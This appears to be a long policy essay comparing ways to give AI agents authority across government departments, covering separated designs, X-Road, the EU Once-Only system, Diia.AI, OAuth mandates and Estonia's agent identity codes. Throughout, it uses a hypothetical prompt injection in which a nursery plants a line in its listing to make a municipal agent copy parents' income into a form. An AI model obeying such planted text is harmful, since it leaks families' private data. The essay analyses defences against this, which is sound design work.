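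The boards are a fairly weak outside check because each agency reviews its own programmes. Congress also made the boards harder to follow with a 1998 law which, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the code, ended the budget office's duty to combine their reports for Congress. The reports included the costs and benefits of matching and the reasons for waiving a cost-benefit analysis.

### Access does not create legal authority

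A department generally has only the powers the law gives it. Statutes allow the benefits agency to decide benefit claims and the municipality to allocate childcare places, and neither gains the other's powers when engineers connect their systems. If childcare law tells the municipality to allocate places by the child's age and the family's address, an official has no legal basis for considering income, even if the connected systems make it easy to look up.

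The Privacy Act applies this principle to records. Agencies may keep only information about a person that is relevant and necessary to a purpose required by statute or executive order. A matching agreement must likewise name its legal authority, and being able to retrieve a record does not satisfy either requirement.

The same principle limits what an agent can do. Suppose the platform lets the birth agent call an "approve claim" operation. The benefits agency's system might accept the call and pay the money, but the award could still be unlawful if the statute requires an official to decide. The parent's consent can't supply the missing power either. Under the Privacy Act, consent lifts the ban on disclosure, but it doesn't give the municipality a legal basis for using the income data.

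The principle of legality strongly supports keeping powers apart, but its support for keeping data apart is weaker. A legislature can pass a law that lets the tax authority answer one question from the benefits agency without changing either body's powers. Where such a law exists, strict separation goes beyond what legality requires.

### Agents that stay on one side of the boundary

A government that accepted the case for separation could give each department its own agent. The register's agent would record the baby's name, the tax authority's agent would produce a statement of income, and the parent would take the statement to the benefits agency's agent. Even with full access to its own department, each agent would have only 25 operations and an excess of 23 or 24, compared with an excess of 93 for a single agent that could use all four departments. The total excess across the four agents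 would be the same, but an attacker who took over one agent would not get the other agents' operations.

This design also blocks the nursery's attempt to get the parents' income by planting a line in its listing. The municipality's agent would read the planted line but would have no income figure to paste. The agent could still ask a parent for the figure, so the nursery would have to fool the parent as well as the agent.

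Another option is a single agent that explains the process and prepares the paperwork but has no access to any department's records. It could tell the parent which four offices to contact, in what order and with which documents. The parent or an official would then take each step, so the parent would have one place to ask and the agent would not need the power to act across departments.

### The GOV.UK assistant

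Britain has tried something close to this second design. *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* (Tarre, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the AI company Anthropic would build and pilot an assistant for the government's website, starting with people looking for work. Anthropic calls it an agentic system that guides people through government processes. It gives career advice, helps people find training, explains what support exists and directs them to the right service. It remembers earlier conversations, and users control what it keeps and can opt out. The announcement mentions no power to read a department's records, submit a claim or decide anything.

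The assistant is still a pilot. In an answer on 16 March 2026, the minister Ian Murray said that the pilot would end soon and that the government would then evaluate the idea, including its accuracy and value (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The government does not appear to have published any results or evaluation.

The assistant's memory could weaken the separation between departments' data. A parent might mention their income while asking about benefits and their depression while asking about returning to work. The departments' databases would stay separate, but the assistant would hold both facts. Letting people control what the assistant remembers helps only if they use those controls.

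GOV.UK Chat is a separate, more limited tool that also runs on Anthropic's Claude model. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the tool's full launch in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from official guidance, does not try to give advice and filters out personal information. In August it was still experimental and used only GOV.UK guidance, according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). The same source shows a user typing "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?" The tool can explain childcare support to that parent but cannot look up whether they qualify.

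The GOV.UK chatbot's mistakes are easier to contain than those of an agent that can act. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, cites the government's figure of 90% accuracy in tests. A wrong answer cannot change a tax record or withdraw a claim, but it can still cost a family money if it persuades them that they don't qualify, and no department would notice the error.

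The British government does not seem to see these limits as permanent. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) says the team is exploring simple transactions, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, as well as handing users over to departments' support staff. An earlier announcement, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, described a possible agent that would update the address on someone's driving licence and register them with a doctor and to vote. It could be available across the country from late 2027. Britain is therefore an example of how a separated design can work, but not of a government choosing separation on principle.

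### The citizen still carries the case

The main drawback of separation is the work it leaves to the citizen. Even with perfect guidance, the parent in the example has to take the same details and documents to four departments and return to check on the claim. Trendall quotes Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, as saying that navigating government has "felt like a full-time job" for too long. This work is hardest for people with little time, unstable housing or poor command of the language, who are often the people the benefits are for.

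Defenders of separation reply that much of the work lies in finding out what to do, which a guiding agent can take over without access to any records. Trendall provides some support for this, reporting that certain government call centres receive around 100,000 calls a day and that the government thinks GOV.UK Chat could handle up to half of the queries. But these are estimates of demand for answers, and are weak evidence of how many people then complete a claim. Defenders also see the remaining steps as useful, because a parent who hands over each document knows which department has it, can correct it first and can decide to stop.

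That reply is least convincing where citizens have to hand over more than the department needs. A parent who proves their income with a payslip may also reveal their employer, pension contributions and bank details. Less would be disclosed if the tax authority told the benefits agency only that the parent's income was below the limit.

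## The case for having each department check every request

The tax authority could give that answer without letting anyone else into its database. Supporters of a federated system want every department to work this way, keeping its own data and deciding for itself whether to answer a question or carry out an action. An agent may take the parent's case from one department to the next, which strict separation would forbid. But a central team can't open the tax records on the tax authority's behalf, as it could on a shared platform.

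Departments need a common way to send each other these questions and answers. A data exchange layer is shared infrastructure that lets them do this while keeping their own databases. The best-known example is X-Road, the open-source software behind Estonia's national layer, X-tee. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS) develops X-Road. According to NIIS's *X-Road Architecture* (2015), data passes directly between two organisations, and the one that owns the data controls who can use each of its services. A central server holds the list of members and the security policy.

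### One question through X-Road

Suppose the benefits agency's claims system needs a parent's total income for last year from the tax authority. Both departments must already have joined X-Road, connected their systems and agreed a contract for using the service. The tax authority must also have given the claims system access. NIIS's *X-Road Security Architecture* (2019) explains that publishing a service doesn't open it to other members. Each department connects through a security server, a gateway that handles the encryption, signatures and logs. NIIS's *Use Case Model for Member Communication* (2015) lists every check these servers make on a request and its response. In outline, the checks work as follows.

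1. The claims system sends the question to the benefits agency's security server, which confirms that the system is registered and normally checks its digital certificate too.
2. That server opens an encrypted connection to the tax authority's security server. It signs the question with the benefits agency's key, logs the question and signature, and sends both.
3. The tax authority's server checks that the service is available and that this particular system may use it. If not, it refuses.
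4. If the system has access, the server verifies the signature, logs the question and passes it to the tax authority's own income system, which looks up the figure.
5. The tax authority's server adds a hash of the question to the answer. A hash is a short code computed from a message, and it changes if anyone alters the message. The server then signs, logs and returns the answer.
6. The benefits agency's server checks the signature and the hash, logs the answer and hands it to the claims system.

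NIIS's *Service Request Returns "Request is not allowed" Error Message* tells a department whose request is refused to contact the service provider, which here is the tax authority. The department can't appeal to a central administrator for access.

The signed answer contains a hash of the question, so either department can later prove which answer belonged to which question. An outside authority also timestamps the logs, usually in batches. If timestamping fails for four hours, the servers by default stop exchanging messages, according to NIIS's *Security Server User Guide*. But an administrator can turn message logging off or limit it to details such as the sender and the time. A log limited this way can't serve as evidence.

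### What the tax authority knows about the caller

X-Road grants access to systems and has no separate access right for a person or a task. According to the guide and NIIS's *How Service Access Rights Are Managed?*, an administrator can give access to a subsystem, which is one registered system within an organisation, or to a group of subsystems. For many services, the administrator can also restrict access to a single endpoint, which is one operation within the service. That is still much broader than the scope for the parents' income.

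| Part of the scope | What the X-Road access right limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data: one total per parent | Which service or endpoint the claims system may call | How much information the service returns |
| Persons: the two parents | Nothing | The claims system can ask about any taxpayer the service covers |
| Purpose: this child's benefit claim | Nothing | The claims system can ask for any reason |
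| Expiry: when the agent submits the claim | Nothing | The right lasts until an administrator removes it |

NIIS's *Message Protocol for REST* (2018) requires only that the header of an X-Road request identify the system sending it. The sender may add the user whose action led to the request, a case number and the name of a third party it represents. But the benefits agency's system fills in these details itself, and X-Road relies on that system to authenticate the user. The signature would help investigators trace a false entry to the benefits agency, though only after the tax authority had answered the request.

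If the benefits agency connects an AI agent to its claims system, the agent gains every access right the system already had, without any new decision by the tax authority. If the agent then requests data about the wrong family, the request looks the same to the tax authority as one from an official handling that family's claim. X-Road does check every request, but its own check covers only whether the requesting system may use the service. This makes an X-Road access right closer to a central platform's service account than supporters of the federated position might like. The main differences are that an X-Road access right can cover a single operation and that the tax authority can withdraw it without asking anyone.

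The benefits agency could instead register the agent as a separate subsystem. Each department would then know when the agent was calling and could grant it only the operations it needed. This would remove its access to all 93 unneeded operations. If the agent misbehaved, the operator of X-Road could block its subsystem without cutting off the rest of the benefits agency. However, the agent could still use the other seven operations for families that had never asked for its help.

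A parent's own agent would be harder to connect, because X-Road's members are organisations. It could connect through a portal run by a member. NIIS's *Third Party Representation Extension for the X-Road Message Protocol* lets a portal name the institution on whose behalf it is making a request, but the portal's organisation still signs the request. If departments adapted this for personal agents, they would have to trust the portal to identify correctly which agent had made the request and for whom.

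### Checks that the data holder can add

The tax authority's income system can make further checks before it looks up the figure. It could require a case number or limit how many people the agent may ask about in an hour. It could also return only "below the limit" instead of the figure. The tax authority's own software would enforce these rules, so the authority could tighten them without waiting for a new version of X-Road.

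The purpose is harder to check. A case number proves little unless the tax authority can confirm that the claim exists and concerns this parent. It could ask the benefits agency, but that is the department whose request it is trying to verify. It could instead ask the population register whether the parent has a new baby, but it would learn something it doesn't need for collecting tax. A department may therefore have to collect more data about a family to protect the data it already holds.

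A token from the parent stating what the agent may ask for could avoid some of this. The tax authority would verify the token without looking into the family's other records. NIIS's *Security Token Extension for the X-Road Protocol* (2017) already describes how to send loosely defined security tokens in the header of an X-Road message. But the departments still have to agree on what a token must contain, and each needs software that can check it.

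Even good checks at each department can miss a harmful combination of requests, like the one the nursery's planted line would trigger. A federated system can prevent that leak by not giving the agent the income figure. The agent would ask the benefits agency to start the claim, and the claims system would get the income directly from the tax authority.

The next version of X-Road should allow more detailed conditions. Kivimäki (2026), in *X-Road 8 “Spaceship” is cleared for launch!*, writes that NIIS plans to release it in mid-December 2026. Departments will be able to negotiate usage agreements that set conditions besides which organisation is asking, and that cover how the recipient may use the data afterwards. For instance, the tax authority could require proof that the other department's security server meets certain standards. That is still a check on the organisation, although the same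 technology could later carry other kinds of proof. The terms on later use will depend on the benefits agency following them, because its claims system will already have the income figure.

### The EU's Once-Only Technical System

The European Union makes a similar exchange depend on the citizen's request. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1724* (2018), the European Commission and the member states set up the Once-Only Technical System (OOTS), which carries official evidence between authorities in different countries. Suppose a student with a Lithuanian school diploma applies for study funding in Finland. The Finnish authority can ask the Lithuanian one for proof of the diploma, but only after an "explicit, freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous request" from the student. The student must then be able to preview the evidence and decide whether the exchange goes ahead. Students may instead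 send the document themselves.

The regulation also limits the Finnish authority to the evidence it requested, which it may use only for that procedure. These rules cover the persons and purpose, which an X-Road access right does not specify, but someone still has to enforce the legal limit on purpose.

These rules have three main exceptions. EU or national law can allow an exchange without the citizen's explicit request. It can also permit automatic exchange without a preview. Procedures set up at EU level with their own method of exchanging evidence can fall outside the system. A government that wanted agents to fetch evidence without a preview could therefore try to change its own law, at least for some procedures.

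The regulation's definition of a user covers people and legal persons such as companies. An agent is neither, so it would have to act for a user, and the article on exchanging evidence doesn't cover how it would do this. An agent could prepare the application and stop at the preview so that the student could check that it had found the right diploma. If the agent also approved the preview, the student might never see what the authority received.

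OOTS went live in December 2023, but many countries took much longer to connect their services. The European Commission's *Once-Only Hub* described a June 2025 test event as for member states that were "(nearly) production-ready", with help for others catching up. Finland launched one of the first working services that year, for higher education funding. *OOTS in production in the European Union* (2026), on Portugal's digital government portal, counts 255 procedures, 377 types of evidence and 95 connected authorities at the start of 2026.

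The European Commission's *About OOTS* gives a figure of more than 1,000 public authorities, but then invites readers to join the "hundreds" that are connecting. The larger number may include authorities that haven't finished connecting. Neither page gives the number of exchanges, so these figures are better evidence of how many authorities could use the system than of how many citizens do.

The Commission also reports that over 91% of people who complete a cross-border procedure through OOTS have a better experience, and that businesses save an average of €5,247 per procedure. It uses these figures to encourage authorities to connect. The 91% figure leaves out people who gave up, who were the most likely to have had trouble.

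### How Diia.AI keeps the model away from the records

Ukraine's Diia.AI already completes some services in a chat, and its developers say it does so without giving the language model any personal data. Digital State UA's *Diia.AI*, an article by a Ukrainian industry alliance, describes the process. After the user logs in and consents, a filter removes names, addresses, document numbers and other identifying details from the request. The model receives only the gist, such as "the user wants to open a business", and identifies the service the user needs. It calls that service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model details of the available services, the information they require and what they return. Diia's own system then adds the personal data and delivers the result to the user.

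At launch, Ukraine's Diia.AI assistant used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as its cloud model. *Diia.AI*, which Fedorov wrote while he was Ukraine's digital minister, says that a local system shields register data from the model and another filter blocks harmful queries. The OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) gives the same account, but Ukraine's national contact point submitted that entry. Neither source cites an independent test of whether the filters work.

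If they do work, this design would keep the parents' income figure safe from the nursery's planted line, because the model would never have it. A misled model could call the wrong service, though, so each department would still have to check what it was asked to do. The design also makes the model less useful, since it can't see that a family's income has fallen and suggest a benefit for that reason, although a fixed rule inside Diia's own system could.

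When Diia.AI launched in open beta in September 2025, the only service it could complete was issuing income certificates. In May 2026 it came to the mobile app, where people can also order residency certificates for themselves and their children, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The assistant also notifies people of traffic fines and gives them a link to pay. The certificates are documents about the user or their child, and none of these services requires several departments to make decisions on one request.

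The usage figures are also modest for a system that Ukraine describes as a national agent. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reported that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and received just over 6,000 certificates, or about three for every 100 users. Many users who received no certificate may only have had a question, since the assistant also gives guidance on more than 150 services. Most of the evidence therefore concerns a chatbot giving advice. The ministry's announcement in May didn't update the totals, and the assistant was still in open beta.

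Ukraine plans for its agent to do more. Danylo Tsvok, the ministry's chief AI officer, told RBC-Ukraine that a parent could write "I've had a baby" and the agent would suggest the necessary paperwork and offer to apply for a baby box, a package of supplies for newborns. That would be closer to the birth example, though simpler than claiming an income-based benefit and a childcare place.

Ukraine has much more experience with exchanging data between ordinary government systems. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *NOBAREG annotated agenda* (2026) reports that Trembita, a Ukrainian exchange layer based on X-Road, handled 17 billion exchanges in five years. It connects 196 data resources through 1,179 web services. Trembita shows that a federated system can work at national scale, but not that departments can judge requests from an AI agent.

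### Estonia's work on verifying agents

Estonia has used X-Road for decades and still considers its existing systems insufficient for agents. Its Information System Authority (RIA) is therefore running a project on how departments can verify whom an agent represents and what it may do. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* lists a budget of €1 million and a schedule from May 2026 to April 2028. A related initiative covers the citizen's side and includes a digital identity for agents with limited powers, a plan announced in the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*.

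RIA also keeps reading, acting and signing apart. Permission to retrieve information shouldn't automatically include permission to act on it, and permission to act doesn't settle who has to sign. If an agent applied for a childcare place, the municipality might therefore have to ask:

- Which agent is this, and which person or organisation is responsible for it?
- Does it represent this parent?
- Did the parent allow it to apply for a place, or only to look at what was available?
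- Has the parent withdrawn that permission?
- Does the parent need to confirm or sign the application?

X-Road can show the municipality which organisation's system sent the application, but that answers only part of the first question. The question about withdrawal is especially hard to answer because RIA wants any further action to stop once someone withdraws permission, so a token that was valid on Monday may be invalid by Wednesday. The municipality could check a live list of withdrawn permissions before every action, but then it couldn't safely act when the list was offline. It could instead accept only tokens that expire after a few minutes, but the agent would have to keep getting new ones for weeks while it followed the benefit claim.

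The project is still at an early stage. It held its launch event in June 2026, and in October RIA had not yet announced a date for consulting suppliers. The plan is to test agents, permission checks and evidence of what the agents did in one complete service, and to choose the detailed design after analysis and testing. Estonia has set out what a department needs to verify, but it has not yet shown a working system that verifies it.

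### The cost of compatible checks

The main objection to the federated position is that every department has to build and maintain its own part of the system. If every pair of departments in a country with 40 of them built its own connection, they would need 780 connections. With a shared exchange layer, they would need only 40, one for each department. But the departments would still have to decide who may use which service and agree on what counts as proof.

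Municipalities could find this especially difficult. If a country has 300 of them and each requires a different proof that an agent represents a parent, an agent that works in one town may fail in the next. RIA warns that without a common system of trust, public services could become fragmented or depend on foreign companies' products.

Defenders of the federated position can reply that departments should share the technology but still decide on requests themselves. X-Road already does some of this. Its security server handles encryption and signatures, and several organisations can share one server, so a small municipality needn't run its own. An administrator can also grant access to a whole group at once. This saves work but can bring back excess authority, because every member of the group gets the same right, including those that don't need it.

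Shared software also helps with the platform supporters' complaint that 40 teams would have to fix the same flaw. NIIS can fix a flaw in the security server once and send the update to everyone. Each operator still has to install it, but a department can refuse requests from servers running an old version. However, a serious flaw in the shared software could affect all 40 departments until they update.

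Updates can take a lot of work when a new version doesn't work with the old one. The version of the OOTS specifications that member states adopted in February 2026 isn't backwards compatible, so national administrations have to plan for the change. Moving to X-Road 8 should be easier, since Kivimäki says the interfaces to departments' own systems will stay the same. Gaia-X's *X-Road 8 Spaceship Development Activities* (2026) says that connecting one exchange layer to another can also require a custom gateway, but that national connections can be reused for exchanges across the EU. Estonia and Finland have reused theirs, so they don't have to build everything again for each authority.

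More checks also create more places where a request can fail. If each of the four departments is available 99% of the time and their failures are independent, all four will be available about 96% of the time. An agent can try again later, but it needs to record what it has already done, or it might submit the benefit claim twice. A central platform has the same problem if it fetches records from separate departments.

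The federated position could also preserve accidental silos, since it lets reluctant department heads refuse requests. A legislature can limit that power without removing the check. The EU regulation, for example, requires authorities that already issue certain evidence in a suitable electronic form to make it available through OOTS. A national law could likewise require the tax authority to answer valid questions about benefit claims, but let it refuse questions about people who haven't made one. But even a willing tax authority can't tell from its own records whether the parent asked this agent to make the claim.

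## The case for having the citizen give the agent a limited mandate

The parent can settle that question by putting the request on record. Supporters of the fourth position want an agent's authority to start with a mandate, a recorded grant that lets another party act for someone within a stated scope. The parent would give the agent a mandate for the tasks that follow the birth and could withdraw it at any time. Each department would verify the mandate before answering.

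People already give mandates to human helpers. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) compares an accountant in Estonia with a bookkeeping agent. The accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her. The tax system can therefore distinguish her from the owner and check what she may do and when her authority ends. If an agent does the same work through the owner's login, the tax system can't distinguish the agent from the owner.

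Ilves, who also co-wrote *The Agentic State*, has a stake in the idea. From October 2026, he was to lead the adoption of AI in the public sector on the council of Eesti.ai, the Estonian government's AI programme, according to *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026), an article in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости.

### How the agent gets a token

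Most of the technology for this exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012, lets a program use someone's account at another service without learning their password. Many websites use it when they ask for access to a visitor's calendar or contacts. It would also work in the birth example.

1. The agent sends the parent to an authorisation server, which is a system that issues tokens, along with a list of the permissions it wants.
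2. The parent logs in to that server with their own digital identity. The agent never receives the password or PIN.
3. The server displays the list, and the parent approves or refuses it.
4. If the parent approves, the server gives the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The department checks that the token comes from a server it trusts, is meant for this department, is still valid and covers the operation.

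OAuth also makes it easier to withdraw permission from an agent that works for weeks. The server can give the agent a longer-lasting refresh token, which can be used only to obtain new access tokens. Suppose an access token lasts five minutes and the agent checks the benefit claim once a day for six weeks, so it needs a new access token for each check. If the parent withdraws the mandate, the server stops issuing access tokens, and any access token the agent still has expires within five minutes. The agent could still submit a claim in that time, so a department might also check with the server before any operation that is hard to reverse.

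Anyone who controls the authorisation server can issue tokens that no parent approved, much as someone who takes over a central platform can use its service accounts. A government can reduce this risk by having the parent sign the mandate with the key on their identity card. The departments could then check the parent's signature, which a compromised server couldn't forge, as well as the server's.

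### A mandate for the birth of a child

Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels with the gaps that Surapani and colleagues described. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396, 2023) lets a program send a structured description instead. Each entry has a type and can list the actions, kinds of data and particular record. In one of the standard's examples, a payment request contains the amount, currency and recipient's account, so the customer approves one payment instead of giving general access to a bank account.

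The standard supplies a format for permissions but doesn't define the types of permission. The server has to reject any type it doesn't recognise, and nobody has defined an international type for "claim family benefit". The four departments would have to agree on one and add fields for the purpose and the persons concerned. The parent's mandate could then contain these permissions.

| Department | The agent may | Limits | Expires |
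|---|---|---|---|
| Population register | Read an identity record | The parent's own name, date of birth and personal number | After 7 days |
| Population register | Register the child's name | This child, and the name the parent has confirmed | On registration, or after 14 days |
| Tax authority | Read income | The parent's own total for last year, for the benefit claim only | When the agent submits the claim, or after 24 hours |
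| Benefits agency | Submit a claim | One claim for this child, after the parent has signed the declaration | On submission, or after 14 days |
| Benefits agency | Read a claim's status | This claim only | When the agency decides, or after 90 days |
| Municipality | Read the available places | Nurseries in this municipality | After 30 days |
| Municipality | Apply for a place | One application to a nursery the parent has chosen, with no income data | On submission, or after 30 days |

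The mandate would also identify the parent, the agent and the purpose, and state whether the agent may pass any of these permissions to another agent.

This mandate covers only one parent's identity record and income, because nobody can grant access to someone else's. The other parent would give the same agent a second, shorter mandate for their own identity record and last year's income. If they refused, the agent could still apply for childcare and, if the law lets one parent do so, register the name, but it couldn't complete the benefit claim. An agent with one parent's login instead of a mandate might have completed the claim anyway, for instance by using an old payslip in a shared folder.

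### The overlap of rights, mandate and policy

A valid mandate doesn't guarantee that the agent may act. What it can do, its effective authority, is the overlap of three things:

**effective authority = citizen's rights ∩ mandate ∩ department's policy**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a request succeeds only if it falls within all three of the citizen's rights, the mandate and the department's policy. The citizen's rights are what the parent could do in person. The mandate is the part of those rights the parent has lent to the agent. The department's policy sets out what the department accepts from an agent, and it includes any legal requirement for a person to sign.

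| Request | Within the parent's rights? | Within the mandate? | Within the department's policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the parent's own income for last year | Yes | Yes | Yes | The tax authority answers |
| Change the parent's address | Yes | No | Yes | The register refuses |
| Read the other parent's income | No | Yes, by mistake | Yes | The tax authority refuses |
| Register the child's name | Yes | Yes | Only with the parent's signature | The agent prepares the form and the parent signs |

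Suppose the parent could perform 40 of the 100 operations by logging in. An agent with the parent's login would have 33 permissions it doesn't need. The mandate removes these, leaving seven operations, and the register's rule about signatures means the agent can finish only six of them alone.

The formula also helps prevent the confused deputy problem. Hardy's compiler could use both the customer's powers and the company's. The formula instead takes the intersection of permissions, so adding a condition can only reduce what the program may do. This works only if each request cites a single mandate. If an agent that serves a thousand families could draw on all their mandates for one request, it could use one family's permissions while acting for another.

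The formula can't assess a combination of requests. Reading the parent's income and applying for a nursery place are both in the mandate, so both would pass, even if the nursery's planted line had led the agent to copy the income figure into the form. The table forbids this copying, but to enforce that, either the municipality would have to reject forms that contain income data or another system would have to apply the limit while the agent runs.

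A department can also set a bad policy. If a municipality refuses all agents, the parent's mandate has no effect there unless a law requires departments to accept valid mandates.

### Passing part of the mandate to another agent

An agent may delegate part of a task to another agent. The parent's assistant might ask a specialist agent, run by another company, to find a nursery. A delegation chain is the sequence of grants of permission from the parent, through one or more agents, to the agent that acts.

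Jones, Nadalin and colleagues' *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020) describes how to record the chain. The assistant sends its token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one for the specialist. The new token still identifies the parent as its subject, and an "act" claim names the specialist as the acting party. If the assistant was already acting for the parent, its name moves down into a nested "act" claim. A simplified version of the token could look like this.

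```
{
  "sub": "parent",
  "scope": "childcare.search childcare.apply",
  "act": {
    "sub": "nursery-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "parents-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The "act" claim is optional. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the token gives the specialist the parent's identity, so the municipality can't tell them apart. A government that wants to know when an agent is acting has to require tokens that include the claim.

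Even then, when a department decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the top level of the token and the current actor. Under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions".

This is a problem for a municipality that has blocked the parent's assistant for misusing its waiting list. If the assistant passes the task to the nursery agent, the municipality can see the assistant's name in the token, but the standard doesn't let it refuse the request on that ground. The authorisation server would have to enforce the ban by refusing to exchange the assistant's token.

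The rule also means every limit has to appear at the top level. The nested entries identify earlier agents but not what each was allowed to do. If the assistant had permission to apply to one nursery and the server mistakenly issued a token for all of them, the municipality would have no earlier limit to compare it with. RFC 8693 leaves the new token's scope to the server's policy, so the format doesn't stop a permission from growing as it passes down the chain. The earlier names are still useful to investigators, but the server writes them and the agents don't sign them.

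Some tokens do make it impossible to widen a permission. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues at Google and two universities described one kind in *Macaroons* (2014). The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and computes a code from the key and the token's identifier. Each new limit produces a new code from the previous one:

- s₀ = H(k, identifier)
- s₁ = H(s₀, "childcare only")
- s₂ = H(s₁, "expires on Friday")

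H is a keyed hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The assistant gives the nursery agent the list of limits and the last code, s₂. The nursery agent can add a limit of its own by computing s₃. To remove "expires on Friday" it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. A department that knows *k* repeats the calculation from the start and rejects the token if the result doesn't match the token's last code.

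Anyone who knows the key *k* can also create tokens, so giving it to four departments would be unwise. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, which let a department verify a token without being able to make one. In both designs, the assistant can narrow a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. This is quick, but the parent may not have a complete list of the agents working for them.

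### Digital wallets and Myinfo

Under a mandate, the agent fetches a record, whereas with a digital wallet the parent already has the record and decides whom to show it to. The wallet is an app that stores credentials, which are statements that an issuer has digitally signed. For example, the tax authority could issue the parent a credential for last year's income. The benefits agency would ask for it, the parent would approve, and the agency would check the tax authority's signature. The tax authority needn't be online for this check, and in many designs it doesn't learn where the parent used the credential.

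A wallet can also reveal part of a credential. In a common format called SD-JWT, the issuer hashes each fact together with a random value and signs the list of hashes. The parent discloses only the facts the agency needs, and the agency checks that their hashes appear in the signed list. To prove that their income is below the limit without revealing the amount, the parent would need either a credential in which the tax authority included that answer as a separate fact or a more advanced kind of proof.

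An income credential proves a fact but doesn't give the agent permission to do anything. It can also be out of date. If the tax authority corrects the parent's income in March, a credential from February still contains the old figure, and the benefits agency may rely on it unless it checks whether the issuer has cancelled the credential.

EU countries must offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, though using it is voluntary. Under the law, wallets should be able to prove that someone has a mandate to represent a person or company, but this was written with human representatives in mind. CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, objects to this in *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) and wants the EU to build a separate identity system that ties an agent's actions to someone accountable. Euractiv asked the European Commission whether it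 planned to extend the wallets to agents, but the Commission did not immediately reply (*Estonia to give digital identities to AI agents*, 2026).

Singapore's Myinfo is closer to a mandate for one retrieval of data. When someone applies for a service, the provider sends a list of the data items it wants. The applicant logs in with Singpass, the national digital identity, reviews the list and agrees. Myinfo then sends the provider the data from government records. The items can be specific enough that a provider can ask for only the yearly total of someone's income, or for a fuller record that separates employment, rent and other sources.

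Myinfo would give the benefits agency a current income figure and spare the parent from uploading a payslip. However, it only supplies data and doesn't let the recipient act at another department, so it would cover reading identity and income but not the name, the claim or the childcare application. It also relies on a person to read the list and approve it. If an agent controlled the parent's phone and gave the approval, that would prove only that someone had unlocked the phone.

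### Estonia's mandates between people

Estonia comes closest to having the whole arrangement, though so far only for people and companies. Each resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which all the state's registers use to identify them. Ilves describes the code as an address rather than a lock, because it appears on invoices and class lists and nobody can log in with it. To log in, a resident needs an identity card or phone-based equivalent and its PIN.

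An Estonian mandate links two of these codes, or a person's code and a company's. It records who grants the permission, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends, and the person granting it often signs digitally. The permissions can be very narrow. Ilves counts at least 191 for tax and customs reporting alone. Company bank accounts divide permissions in a similar way. One employee can view the balance, another can prepare payments, and only a board member can approve payments above a certain amount. An agent would need the same distinctions between reading, acting and signing.

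Estonia also has a shared system, Pääsuke, that helps people manage these rights and departments verify them. RIA says Pääsuke covers connected services, so a department that hasn't joined would still need its own method. Residents are used to the underlying technology. By Ilves's figures, Estonia's roughly 1.4 million people give more than 100 million digital signatures and log in nearly 500 million times a year. These figures count signatures and logins rather than mandates, so they are only indirect evidence that people would manage an agent's permissions carefully.

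### The plan for an agent code

On 17 June 2026, the Estonian government announced that it would create digital identities for AI agents, called "AI ID codes". Prime Minister Kristen Michal had backed the proposal, which came from the Eesti.ai advisory board. The government said that people, companies and organisations would be able to give agents limited powers instead of access to everything. An agent might be allowed only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act below a financial limit. Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible, according to the public broadcaster's report, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (ERR News, 2026).

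Ilves says Estonia does not intend to grant agents new rights or legal personhood, in response to foreign coverage that went further than the plan, such as a Bloomberg headline about giving legal rights to AI bots. In the design Ilves describes, a person would request a "linked machine identity", which would be tied to its owner and listed in a separate register. It would have a code in the same format as a personal code but probably starting with 9. Mandates would attach to this code as they already do to an accountant's.

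The code would belong to the person's software in general instead of to one program. Ilves credits the argument for this to Taavi Kotka, a former government chief information officer, who points out that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. Registering each one would be tiresome, and the registrations would soon be out of date.

But a single code per person makes least privilege harder to enforce. If the parent used one agent for the birth and another to book holidays, both would act under the same code. The tax authority would know that the parent's software was requesting the income figure, but not which program. Unless each agent also had its own token, the holiday agent could use the mandate meant for the birth. A single code could work well for linking the parent to their agents, provided each agent had its own permissions.

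### The dispute over the draft law

The government moved quickly from the announcement to a bill. Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) reported on 19 October that other public bodies had 12 days to comment on the draft, and that practitioners, state institutions and lawyers had already criticised it. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, wanted to speed up the law's adoption.

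The plan had also become smaller. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by ERR, says the government had first intended to let both people and companies register agents, with several allowed per person. Under the draft, only individuals could register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. This is a more cautious trial, but it excludes a company's bookkeeping agent, the example Ilves uses to explain why the code is needed.

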